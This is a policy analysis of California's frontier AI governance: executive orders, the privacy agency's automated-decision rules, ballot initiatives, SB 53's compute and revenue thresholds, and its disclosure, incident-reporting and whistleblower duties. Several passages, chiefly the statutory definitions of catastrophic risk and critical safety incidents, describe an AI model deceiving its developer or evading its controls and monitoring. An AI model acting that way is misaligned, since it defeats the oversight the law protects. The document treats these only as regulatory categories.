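- Should the state require every large frontier developer to have an independent verification organization on site, carrying out periodic audits and evaluations?
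- Should someone independent verify the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers must already file?
- Should frontier models have a "kill switch", with an independent organization checking regularly that it works?
- Should the definition of a critical safety incident cover more cases in which developers lose control of a model, including the recent ones?

On the second question, the governor's press release described a proposal for third parties to write companies' safety plans, but the question in the order is only about verifying them.

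All four questions concern duties for private companies, and Newsom couldn't impose any of those duties by executive order. But he could have officials and experts draft proposals in two months, while the legislature was out of session. He published their recommendations on 18 November (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026), in time for legislators to turn them into bills for the new session. This is probably the best use of an executive order in this field, because it can save months of preparation for a law that regulates developers.

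### Agency rules

An agency can bind private companies if a statute authorizes it to write rules. The process is deliberately slow. The agency publishes a proposal, takes comments for at least 45 days, and takes more comments if it makes substantial changes. It must finish within a year of the first notice. The state's Office of Administrative Law then checks that the agency had authority for the rule and wrote it clearly, but does not judge whether the rule is good policy. Agencies can issue emergency rules much faster, but these normally lapse after 180 days.

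The California Privacy Protection Agency's rules on automated decisions took far longer than a year. In November 2020, voters passed Proposition 24, which created the agency and required it to write rules letting consumers opt out of some automated decisions and learn how businesses make them. The final rules were due by 1 July 2022, but the agency didn't publish its first draft on automated decisions until November 2023. That draft covered even software that merely helped a human decide.

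In November 2024 the agency's board voted 4 to 1 to begin formal rulemaking on a revised version. It covered technology that replaced human decision-making or "substantially facilitated" it, meaning that a person used the output as a key factor. It also applied to businesses that profiled people for targeted advertising or used their data to train certain AI systems. Alastair Mactaggart, the property developer who had led the campaign for Proposition 24, cast the dissenting vote. He thought the rules went far beyond privacy. Business groups agreed, and cited the agency's estimate that compliance would cost billions of dollars.

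Newsom could not order the agency to change the draft, because an independent five-member board runs it and he appoints only two of the members. Instead, he wrote to the board on 23 April 2025, warning that the rules could have unintended consequences and impose costs that would threaten California's lead in technology. He urged the board to stay within the mandate voters had given it. The board had told its staff to narrow the draft before he wrote, so it is hard to say how much the letter changed, but it did make it easier for members who wanted a narrower rule to defend their position.

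The board adopted the final text on 24 July 2025, and the Office of Administrative Law approved it that September. The board had made several large cuts:

- The rules now apply only when technology replaces or "substantially replaces" a human decision-maker.
- Targeted advertising no longer triggers the right to opt out of automated decisions, and neither does the use of personal data to train AI.
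- Insurance, criminal justice and essential goods came off the list of significant decisions. Lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare stayed on it.
- The text no longer refers to "artificial intelligence" at all.

The remaining duties are still substantial. From 1 January 2027, a business that uses automated decision-making technology for a significant decision must tell people beforehand, explain on request how the system reached its result, and in many cases let them opt out or appeal to a human. A business can avoid these duties by putting a person in charge who understands the output, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Labor and privacy groups objected that companies would claim this exemption too easily. The argument for the narrower definition is that it spares thousands of ordinary businesses from treating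 a spreadsheet as an automated decision-maker, and gives them a reason to keep a competent human involved.

The state's civil-rights rules on automated hiring kept the broader definition, covering any computational process that makes an employment decision or helps a human make one. The Civil Rights Council, which writes regulations under California's employment discrimination law, brought the rules into force on 1 October 2025. Suppose software scores every job applicant, and a recruiter who understands the scores reads each application and can overrule them. The civil-rights rules apply, while the privacy agency's rules on automated decisions do not, because a human is making the decision.

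The council's rules require less of employers than the privacy agency's do. They create no right to opt out. They clarify that the existing ban on discrimination applies to software, including software bought from a vendor, and they require employers to keep the related records for four years. If an applicant sues, evidence that the employer tested the tool for bias, or failed to, can count in court. The council's rules met less opposition than the privacy agency's new rights did, probably because the council was interpreting a prohibition that businesses already had to obey.

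Agencies are well suited to setting technical details that will need revision, such as what counts as an adequate test, because they can change a threshold without waiting for the legislature. But if the legislature also leaves the central policy choice to an agency, it may wait years for a decision, and industry and the governor can still pressure an independent board.

### Ballot measures

Californians can write a statute themselves, bypassing the legislature and the governor. The sponsor files the text with the attorney general, who prepares an official title and summary. Sponsors of a 2026 measure then had to collect 546,651 valid signatures. They could withdraw the measure any time before it qualified for the ballot, which makes the process useful even to people who would rather not run a campaign.

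The state's privacy law began with such a withdrawal. In 2018 Mactaggart collected enough signatures for a privacy initiative and offered to drop it if the legislature passed a law he could accept, which it did on the last possible day. He returned with Proposition 24 two years later, partly because he feared that lawmakers would weaken the compromise.

In January 2026 Alexander Oldham, a Californian, filed the amended text of initiative 25-0034A1, which would have gone much further than SB 53. *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* (Oldham, 2026) proposed a seven-member California AI Safety Commission. The governor would have appointed three members, the attorney general two, and the leadership of each legislative house one.

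The commission would have regulated companies that do substantial frontier AI research in California and meet tests of size and capability. Each would have needed a plan for preventing or compensating for five kinds of harm: lost jobs, threats to safety, loss of human control, damage to democracy, and concentration of power. Before a major increase in a model's capabilities, a company whose plan the commission had certified would have had to give 14 days' notice and could then have gone ahead. Any other company would have had to give 45 days' notice, and the commission could have delayed the increase for up to 180 days.

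To order a delay, the commission would have had to find that a certified competitor was already using better protections, and it could never have used these orders to delay the whole industry. The aim was to stop careless companies from overtaking careful ones, but if every company neglected the same danger, the commission could not have delayed any of them over it. It could then have issued only an emergency order, which would have required substantial evidence of an imminent catastrophe, an imminent loss of human control, or a company bypassing its safety controls. Emergency orders would have lasted 14 days, with extensions of up to 60 days after a hearing.

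Companies that defied an order could have faced penalties of up to 20% of their California revenue for the period of the violation. Executives could have faced personal fines and, for the worst deliberate violations, two to six years in prison.

The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), the legislature's nonpartisan fiscal adviser, and the state's finance director estimated that the commission would cost tens of millions of dollars a year. Fees and penalties on the companies would generally have covered this. The initiative set an annual charge of up to 0.5% of a company's California revenue, capped at $20 million, so three companies at the cap would have paid a total of $60 million a year. The state might have had to lend up to $10 million at the start. The larger fiscal question was whether companies would move research or investment out of California, which would reduce state tax revenue.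 The office called that uncertain and gave no figure.

The children's initiative had much stronger backing. In October 2025 Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which would have kept certain companion chatbots away from minors. Nine days later the advocacy group Common Sense Media filed the California Kids AI Safety Act, which drew on the vetoed bill and added independent safety audits, a ban on selling children's data, and a right for individuals to sue. Cease, Weaver and colleagues (2025), in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, expected it to qualify for the ballot but said its sponsors might withdraw it in return for a compromise bill. OpenAI filed a rival measure, and in January 2026 it and Common Sense Media agreed to combine their proposals.

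None of these AI initiatives reached the November 2026 ballot. The legislature instead passed its own child safety measures, and on 10 September Newsom signed 13 bills to protect children from technology. The threat of an initiative may have helped the measures pass, but child safety was already popular enough with lawmakers that they might have acted anyway.

### Why voter-passed laws are hard to fix

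Under the California Constitution, the legislature can't amend or repeal a statute that voters passed unless the voters approve the change or the original measure permits it. A measure's sponsors therefore choose how easily the legislature can change it. Proposition 24 lets a simple majority of each house amend it, provided the change furthers the measure's purpose. Oldham's initiative would have required a two-thirds vote of each house, and another public vote for any amendment that narrowed its coverage or weakened enforcement.

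Supporters of a strict law have a good reason to make it hard to amend, because companies can lobby for years after a vote, when the public has stopped paying attention. But companies can also lock in rules they like. In 2020, Uber, Lyft and other app companies spent about $200 million on Proposition 22, which let them keep treating drivers as contractors. Amending it requires a seven-eighths vote of each house. An AI company could sponsor a mild safety law with a similar clause and make a stricter one nearly impossible to pass.

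AI also changes quickly between elections. Oldham's text shows how quickly a technical rule can go wrong. Until the new commission wrote its own definition, an improvement of 20% or more on any of four named tests would have counted as one sign of a major increase in capability. One of those tests was GSM8K, a set of school-level math problems. Leading models had been scoring above 90% on it since about 2024, so a 20% improvement would have put them above the maximum score of 100%. Under Oldham's text, the commission could have named new tests and would have reviewed its definitions at least once a year. Any AI initiative needs a similar provision, or voters will have to correct its mistakes at a later election.

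### The veto as a bargaining tool

Most AI policy in California still comes from ordinary statutes, over which the governor's greatest power is the veto. The legislature hasn't overridden one in more than four decades, even when one party held enough seats to do it. Once a policy bill passes, the governor can only accept or reject the whole of it. Legislators therefore negotiate with the governor's staff while they can still amend a bill.

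Newsom has often rejected a broad bill and then signed a narrower one. When he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he asked experts to study frontier models and promised to keep working with the legislature in its next session (Governor of California, 2024). The experts' report became the basis of SB 53, which Kuang's *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans* (Lost Coast Outpost, 2026) called a compromise that required transparency rather than giving the state control. In 2025 he signed SB 243, which requires disclosures and self-harm protocols for companion chatbots, instead of the restrictions in AB 1064.

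A bill on AI in the workplace had a similar history. Newsom vetoed SB 7 in 2025, objecting to "overly broad restrictions" and unfocused notice requirements. In September 2026 he signed a law that forbids employers from relying only on AI to discipline or fire someone (Governor of California, *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger*, 2026). The veto may have produced a better-drafted law. Public opinion had also shifted since the veto, and labor unions had kept up the pressure.

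A governor who vetoes a bill to get a better one also loses time. SB 53 took effect 15 months after the SB 1047 veto, without the outside audits and shutdown capability that SB 1047 required. Two years after the veto, the governor used Executive Order N-9-26 to ask officials how to bring both back. Whether the delay was worthwhile depends on how good SB 1047 was. Opponents of the bill can fairly say that the state avoided locking in untested requirements, while supporters can say that those requirements would have been in place when the 2026 incidents occurred.

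### When the governor leaves

Executive orders stay in force after a governor's term ends, until a successor changes or rescinds them, which takes one signature. Alex Alben, who teaches law at UCLA, made this point about Newsom's orders in the Daily Bruin's *California's AI regulations could shift with November governor's race, experts say* (2026). He considered the orders a fine blueprint but limited in reach, and doubted that a government task force would have the staff and expertise to add much on AI and jobs, the subject of a May 2026 order. As governor, Becerra could rescind even Newsom's mostly symbolic order of 30 September 2026, which "permanently" declares that California will call artificial intelligence by that name.

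Some of the work will outlast the executive orders. In 2024 the legislature put parts of N-12-23 into a statute, SB 896, including the reports on the benefits and risks of generative AI. Both 2027 deadlines in N-9-26 fall after Newsom leaves office. If Becerra dropped them, the agency would still have to carry out SB 813 and AB 1405, though it would do so more slowly. A new governor could more easily undo the procurement work by letting the N-5-26 certifications lapse, unless the state has already written them into its contracting rules.

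In his last weeks in office, Newsom is trying to use another executive order the same way he used N-9-26. KQED's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* (2026) reports that he said on 1 December he would sign it the following week so that agencies could begin preparing for AI safety bills the legislature had not yet passed. Under such an order, agencies can plan, recruit and draft procedures, but they can't enforce a bill before it becomes law.

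Newsom had also considered calling a special session but wanted legislative leaders to agree first, according to Focal News' *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety* (2026). By December he thought Becerra was more likely to call one, Focal News reported in *Newsom to Fast-Track AI Safety Rules as California Transition Looms* (2026). If Becerra called the session in January and lawmakers adjourned it by the end of March, an ordinary statute passed there could take effect around the end of June 2027, six months earlier than one passed in the regular session.

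## Deciding which developers and models to cover

A law on dangerous AI models needs a trigger, or threshold, that determines which companies it covers. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, counts the choice of trigger among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. Lawmakers can base the trigger on training compute, training cost, company revenue, tested capability, number of users or kind of use. SB 53 uses training compute to determine which models it covers and company revenue to determine how much their developers must do.

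The experts whom Newsom convened after he vetoed SB 1047 proposed three practical tests for any trigger: how early a developer can know that it is covered, how easily anyone can measure the quantity it relies on, and whether outsiders can check the result (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*). They cited an earlier AI rule in New York that let companies decide for themselves whether they were covered, and there was little sign of compliance.

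### Training compute

Compute meets the first test well because a developer has to budget for chips before it starts training. It meets the third fairly well because companies that operate data centers can see roughly how much computing a customer uses. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, adds that regulators have been able to roughly predict what a new model will be able to do by using "scaling laws", which relate the size of a training run to the model's performance.

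A developer can estimate its own position with the rule of thumb of 6 × parameters × tokens. Take a "dense" model, which uses all its parameters on every token, with 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of text:

6 × (1 × 10^12) × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations

That is above 10^26, so SB 53 covers it. Many newer models use only some of their parameters on each token, and only these "active" parameters go into the formula. With 50 billion active parameters and 30 trillion tokens, the result is:

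6 × (5 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 operations

SB 53 does not cover this model, which is below the threshold by a factor of 11 even though it learned from more text.

The formula describes pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts the compute used for both toward the total, along with that used for any other material modification. A developer that spends 9 × 10^25 operations on pretraining and 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning therefore exceeds the threshold, with a total of 1.1 × 10^26. Including these later stages matters more as their share of training compute grows. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) reported estimates that this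 share had risen from about 1% to between 10% and 20%.

The statute is less clear about a company that modifies another developer's model. Suppose a start-up downloads the trillion-parameter model and spends 10^22 operations fine-tuning it. A frontier developer is a person who "has used, or intends to use" the required computing power, and the start-up has used about a ten-thousandth of it. The most natural reading is that the start-up has no obligations under the statute. This exemption is sensible for the thousands of businesses that adapt models to their own work, but it would also cover a company that fine-tunes a model to remove its safeguards.

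### Revenue

Once a developer has crossed the compute threshold, its revenue determines its duties.

| Developer | Duties under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| No model above 10^26 operations, whatever its revenue | None |
| Frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less | Publish basic facts about each new frontier model it releases; report critical safety incidents; make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk; respect whistleblower protections |
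| Large frontier developer | All of these, plus a frontier AI framework, published summaries of risk assessments, reports to Cal OES on risks from internal use, and an anonymous channel for staff concerns |

A start-up with $40 million in revenue that trained the trillion-parameter model would be in the second row, but it would move to the third if it belonged to a group with $2 billion in sales, because the law adds up the revenue of all affiliates. A company with $50 billion in revenue whose largest model is the 9 × 10^24 one would have no duties. SB 53's civil penalties also apply only to large frontier developers.

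The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added the revenue test late, in July 2025, with a $100 million threshold to avoid burdening smaller start-ups. By September the bill's threshold was $500 million, one of several changes that the committee (2025) attributed to opponents' concerns.

Revenue is easy to measure and roughly indicates which companies can afford a compliance department, but it is a poor measure of danger. A lab with billions from investors and no sales counts as small. The test also uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, so a company whose sales pass $500 million in March does not become a large frontier developer until the following January. The California Legislature acknowledged part of the problem in the bill's findings, where it wrote that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that new legislation may then be necessary.

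### Cost, capability, users and uses

**Training cost** was the second half of the test in SB 1047, which would have covered models above 10^26 operations only if the computing also cost more than $100 million. The cost floor was meant to release models from the law as computing became cheaper. A chip that performs a thousand trillion operations a second would need about 33 million hours to train the trillion-parameter model. That would cost $133 million at $4 an hour, so the bill would have applied, but only $67 million at $2 an hour, so an equally capable model would have been exempt. New York's frontier-model law, the RAISE Act, had a similar $100 million floor until amendments replaced it with California's wording in March 2026, according to Maldonado's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*.

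**Tested capability** comes closest to what lawmakers fear. A law could cover any model that gives a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, however little it cost to train. But developers can't run the final test until training is over, which is too late for duties that concern training itself. Ball and Ramakrishnan mainly object that experts still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them, so it is unwise to base a law's coverage on them. They add that such a trigger gives developers a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities. A developer could also split the dangerous capability between two models. In their example, one is a skilled autonomous agent that lacks secret biological knowledge, and the other is a weak model that has it.

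**Number of users** indicates how much of society would suffer if a model failed. The European Union gives online platforms extra duties once they have 45 million monthly users there, and its AI Act lets regulators consider whether a model has 10,000 registered business users. A trigger based on users misses a dangerous model that few people use. It also works badly for open-weight models, because others can run them and the developer may not know how many users they have.

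Rules based on **kind of use** suit harms that depend on context, such as unfair hiring, and they apply whichever model the employer chose. They can also apply very broadly. Ball and Ramakrishnan examined HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required risk plans for AI that materially affects access to a job. They thought a small business might have needed a plan just to advertise a vacancy on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Use-based rules also do little about a model that deceives its own developer during training, before it has any users.

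### Capable models that fall below the line

Some of the most capable systems may need surprisingly little training compute. Bommasani and colleagues listed QwQ-32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, among the noteworthy frontier models of March 2025. The model has about 32 billion parameters. Even if Alibaba trained it on 30 trillion tokens, the formula gives less than 6 × 10^24 operations, about 6% of California's threshold.

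Developers can make a small model capable through distillation, which means training it on the outputs of a larger one. The small model gains much of the larger model's ability, but SB 53 doesn't clearly count the larger model's compute toward the small model's total. New York's law originally covered distilled models explicitly, but the March 2026 amendments removed that clause. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether, when a large model writes training data for a small one, the compute used to generate that data should count. They ask the same about training runs that fail and restart. States could answer these questions differently, so a model could be "frontier" in one state but not in another.

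Developers can also improve a model's answers by using more computing after training, when the model responds to a prompt. SB 53 does not count this inference-time computing. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first prominent model to improve its answers by "thinking" for longer before it replied. The smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and math, yet Ball and Ramakrishnan thought SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it. A company could also run hundreds of small models as a team, each below the threshold.

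Models used only inside the company are a smaller gap. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a large enough model, whether or not it sells access. But it must publish a transparency report only when it gives the model to a third party for use. If a large developer keeps its best model for its own research, Cal OES gets a summary of the risk assessments, but the public gets no report on that model. If a smaller frontier developer keeps a model internal, the state may learn nothing about it until there is a critical safety incident.

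Open-weight models from outside California are harder to regulate. SB 53 makes no exception for foreign developers, but California has little power over a company with no offices, staff or assets in the United States. A Californian firm that offers such a model to customers probably isn't a frontier developer either, because it didn't train the model, so nobody within the state's reach would have duties under the law. Lawmakers could cover other companies, such as those that supply computing power. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that SB 1047 included obligations for these suppliers, whereas SB 53 covers only developers. Regulating suppliers would still not cover someone who runs the model at home. According to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less.

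### Whether a fixed threshold can last

A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year because developers keep building bigger ones. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) identified xAI's Grok-3 as the first model in its data above 10^26 operations. It projected about 30 notable models above that line by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. Maldonado calls the result a "compliance tax" on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk. But the projection counts models, not companies, and a large developer can apply a safety framework it has already written to its next ten models. The revenue test also spares smaller newcomers the most expensive duties.

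At the same time, any given capability gets cheaper, so models that have it can fall below the threshold for coverage. *The Price of Progress* (2025, revised March 2026) estimates that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. It also cites earlier estimates ranging from a factor of about 3 a year on one math test to 1,000 a year at some levels of performance, so the rate depends heavily on the test.

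These are prices for running models, and they fall partly because chips improve and companies compete. The compute needed to train a model of a given ability probably falls more slowly. Even if it falls only threefold a year, a capability that takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations today would take 4 × 10^25 next year, well under California's threshold, and about 4 × 10^24 in three years.

According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *RTFB*, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's new bill, AB 1, would lower the threshold to 10^25 operations. The European Union uses the same threshold. If the training compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, this tenfold cut would offset about two years of that decline. The bill would still not cover the model with 50 billion active parameters, although training that model on another 4 trillion tokens would bring it over the threshold.

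Whether the compute threshold should rise or fall depends on the law's purpose. According to SB 53's findings, legislation should track the frontier while sparing smaller companies behind it, which implies raising the threshold as the frontier advances. But if the concern is a particular ability, such as designing a pathogen, the threshold should fall, because the ability is no less dangerous when models need less compute to achieve it. No single threshold can serve both purposes for long. Bommasani and colleagues advised against using compute alone and thought it might work best as an easy first filter for finding developers that deserve closer scrutiny.

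### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base coverage on the company rather than the model. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the past calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare AI developers to banks. A regulator can approve a drug as a product because it rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but a failure in one of a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. An AI company can likewise cause harm through conduct unrelated to a model's size, such as letting a foreign government steal a secret training method or failing to notice that an employee is sabotaging its safety systems.

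This approach also avoids some disputes over definitions. If a law requires a report on every "new" model, a developer can argue that a major upgrade is just a new version of an old model. The law could instead require a covered company to report at regular intervals on dangerous capabilities in anything it is training, storing or offering.

One objection to a trigger based on AI spending is that companies would spread their spending across subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts already know how to treat related companies as one, and that so few firms are near the frontier that it would be obvious. They concede that they have no very good answer for dangerous models from companies that spend little. Bommasani and colleagues had cautioned that ordinary company-level thresholds can miss such developers, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek as a small organization with an influential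 model. They also warned that these thresholds can catch huge companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. A trigger based on AI spending excludes those companies but can still miss small developers with influential models.

Dollar thresholds also become outdated. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. At that quarter's rate, the company spends $1 billion about every nine days, though some of that pays for serving customers.

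The December 2026 bill SB 27 combines both ideas by applying its strictest duties to a "very large frontier developer", which has spent more than $1 billion on frontier research and development in the past 12 months and has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, give this definition in *Analyzing SB 27*. A combined trigger seems best for rules about how leading companies behave, because it leaves out a bank that buys AI from others and a university with one big model. It also leaves out cheap but dangerous models, which would need a separate rule based on capability.

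### Letting an agency change the trigger

Any of these numbers will need revision, and a statute can assign that job in several ways.

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* would have required the Government Operations Agency to set new compute thresholds by regulation. If the agency had not acted by 1 January 2027, the original definition would have stayed in force. The bill would also have adjusted its dollar amounts for inflation each year.

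An earlier version of SB 53 let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer, but the legislature removed that power in 2025, along with making other concessions to opponents. Only a new statute can now change the threshold, though the state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. Much as the working group suggested, the department has to consider whether companies can tell in advance that they are covered and whether outsiders can verify it. It must also align its advice with any federal definition that fits the law's purposes.

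The European Union gives its regulators more freedom. The European Commission can amend the AI Act's thresholds itself. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, but its developer can rebut the presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. A scientific panel can also alert the Commission to dangers from models below that threshold.

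Delegation is faster than legislation, but it lets officials extend a law to companies that no legislator voted to regulate. It can also leave a developer halfway through a training run unsure which rules will apply when it finishes. California could limit both problems by letting an agency move the threshold only within a range set in statute, and only after several months' notice. The agency should also be able to change the metric, as Bommasani and colleagues recommended, because adjusting the threshold won't help if compute stops being a useful guide to risk. It would still have to start early, because an ordinary California rulemaking can take a year. At a threefold annual decline, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by two-thirds in that time.

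## Requiring disclosure and incident reports

SB 53 requires the developers it covers to explain in writing how they manage catastrophic risk, publish most of that explanation, follow it, and report certain incidents to the state. The law does not set a safety standard that their models must meet.

### The expert report behind the law

Most of this design follows *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked three people to lead it: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment and now at Anthropic. Bommasani and colleagues wrote the text. They released a draft in March 2025, collected comments, and published the final version on 17 June, about three months before SB 53 became law.

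The report did not endorse any bill. It reviewed existing research and history rather than waiting for AI to cause measurable harm. The experts also accepted modeling, simulations and past cases as evidence, because the science of testing AI is too young to offer anything comparable to the randomized trials that medical regulators can use. The cases came from the early internet, consumer products and energy. Tobacco companies, for example, had known far more about the dangers of smoking than they told the public.

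The experts called their approach "trust but verify". Developers understand their own models better than any state agency does, so the state should let them design the safeguards. But they also have reasons to withhold bad news, so the state should make them publish what they do and have independent people check it. Ziosi argues for starting with disclosure because it produces evidence that legislators can use to write the next law. Rules that come too early can entrench bad policy, but waiting too long leaves people exposed.

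SB 53 put the report's proposals on public disclosure, whistleblowers and incident reports into law, along with its advice to keep the thresholds under review. It left out mandatory outside checks and legal protection for outside researchers who test models. The July 2025 version of the bill would have required annual audits starting in 2030, and the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee said the delay would give a new auditing industry time to grow. The final law only requires large developers to disclose how much they involved outside evaluators.

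### What counts as a catastrophe, and what counts as an incident

Nearly every duty in the law depends on one of two definitions. The California Legislature defined a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or release of one, will materially contribute to a disaster of a certain size. More than 50 people must die or suffer serious injury, or property damage and losses must exceed $1 billion. All of the harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

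- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- commits a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that people could find in much the same form outside an AI model. It also excludes lawful federal activity, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

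SB 53 counts only harm from a "single incident" toward a catastrophic risk, so it probably excludes large losses spread across many small crimes. If criminals used a model to run 200,000 separate scams that took $10,000 each, the victims would lose $2 billion, but each scam would probably count as its own incident.

A critical safety incident, which a developer must report, is any of four events:

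1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside any "evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and it must show "materially increased catastrophic risk".

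Only the deception category can cover a near miss. If a foreign government stole the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to report the theft to Cal OES until it led to an injury or the thieves caused a catastrophe.

The statute's whistleblower provisions define the same term more broadly. Under that definition, a theft of weights qualifies if it damages property, even if the model is not a frontier model. But the broader definition only helps determine which employees are protected, so it does not widen the duty to report.

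### What developers must write, and who reads it

| Document | Deadline | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Review at least once a year; publish material changes within 30 days | Anyone |
| Transparency report | Before or at the release of a new or substantially modified frontier model | Anyone |
| Summary of risk assessments on internal use | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Cal OES, in confidence |
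| Critical safety incident report | 15 days after the developer discovers the incident | Cal OES, in confidence |
| Warning of an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours after discovery | The police or another suitable authority |

The frontier AI framework is the center of the law. A large frontier developer must describe its approach to ten subjects:

- using national and international standards and industry best practice;
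- setting and testing thresholds for dangerous capabilities;
- applying safeguards when a model reaches them;
- reviewing those tests and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
- using third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
- updating the framework;
- protecting unreleased weights from theft or tampering;
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
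- making sure, through its internal governance, that staff follow the framework;
- managing risks from internal use, including a model that gets around oversight.

The developer must then comply with what it wrote, but the law doesn't specify how good any of it has to be. Before the final votes, the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee said that the bill set no particular standards and that developers would have to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. On that reading, a company that never hires outside evaluators could comply by saying so.

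The transparency report is a shorter document about one model. Every frontier developer must give its website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, and the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and the other steps it took to follow its framework. It can put all this in a "system card", the technical document that leading companies already publish with new models.

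If a developer gives another organization access to a model mainly to develop or evaluate it, that does not count as a release, and the developer does not have to publish a transparency report. This exception is sensible because requiring a report before each outside test would give developers a reason to skip the test.

Models used only inside the company are harder to regulate. A developer may run its most capable model for months before it sells access to anyone, and its engineers may give that model wide access to the company's computers. SB 53 was unusual in covering this period. It requires the developer to send Cal OES a summary of "any assessment" of internal risk, but no summary is required if the developer hasn't done an assessment. The developer's framework must describe how it assesses internal risks, but the developer decides how often and how thoroughly to assess them.

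An incident report gives the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to a secure portal for these reports and for the quarterly summaries. The public can also report incidents through the portal, but the agency is only required to review developers' reports. None of the filings are open to public records requests. Cal OES and the attorney general may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, after weighing trade secrets and security.

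### Redactions, false statements and whistleblowers

A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the protected information, and keep the full version for five years. No state office has a routine right to read the full version, so an official who suspected a company of redacting embarrassing test results by falsely calling them trade secrets would probably need to open an investigation to find out.

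The law also forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers may not mislead anyone about whether they are following their frameworks. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable at the time, so an honest mistake in a safety test is not a violation. The ban may prove to be one of the law's most useful parts because it covers interviews and blog posts as well as required documents.

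Employees are the state's main source of information that companies would rather withhold. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing or silencing a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. The employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone at the company with authority over the problem. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. They must share these reports with officers and directors each quarter, but withhold a report from any officer or director accused in it.

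Covered employees have strong protection. An employee who sues must show that the report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. A court can stop the retaliation while the case continues and award attorney's fees to an employee who wins.

But few people have this protection, because it covers only employees whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticized late amendments that narrowed eligibility. An engineer who trains models and happens to discover a danger may not qualify. California's general whistleblower law would still protect her if she reported a violation of law, but in this field a worker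 may well see something dangerous that breaks no law.

### How companies have complied since January 2026

When SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, the largest developers had little new to write, because most had already published safety frameworks voluntarily. According to Brookings, the law as a whole largely requires practices that companies already claimed to follow.

Those frameworks vary in quality. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter controls on AI, credited Meta's framework with more detail on threat identification, but urged the company to make its thresholds measurable and set up a way to audit the framework. It rated the quality of Meta's written whistleblowing policy as reasonable, but found that the company had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

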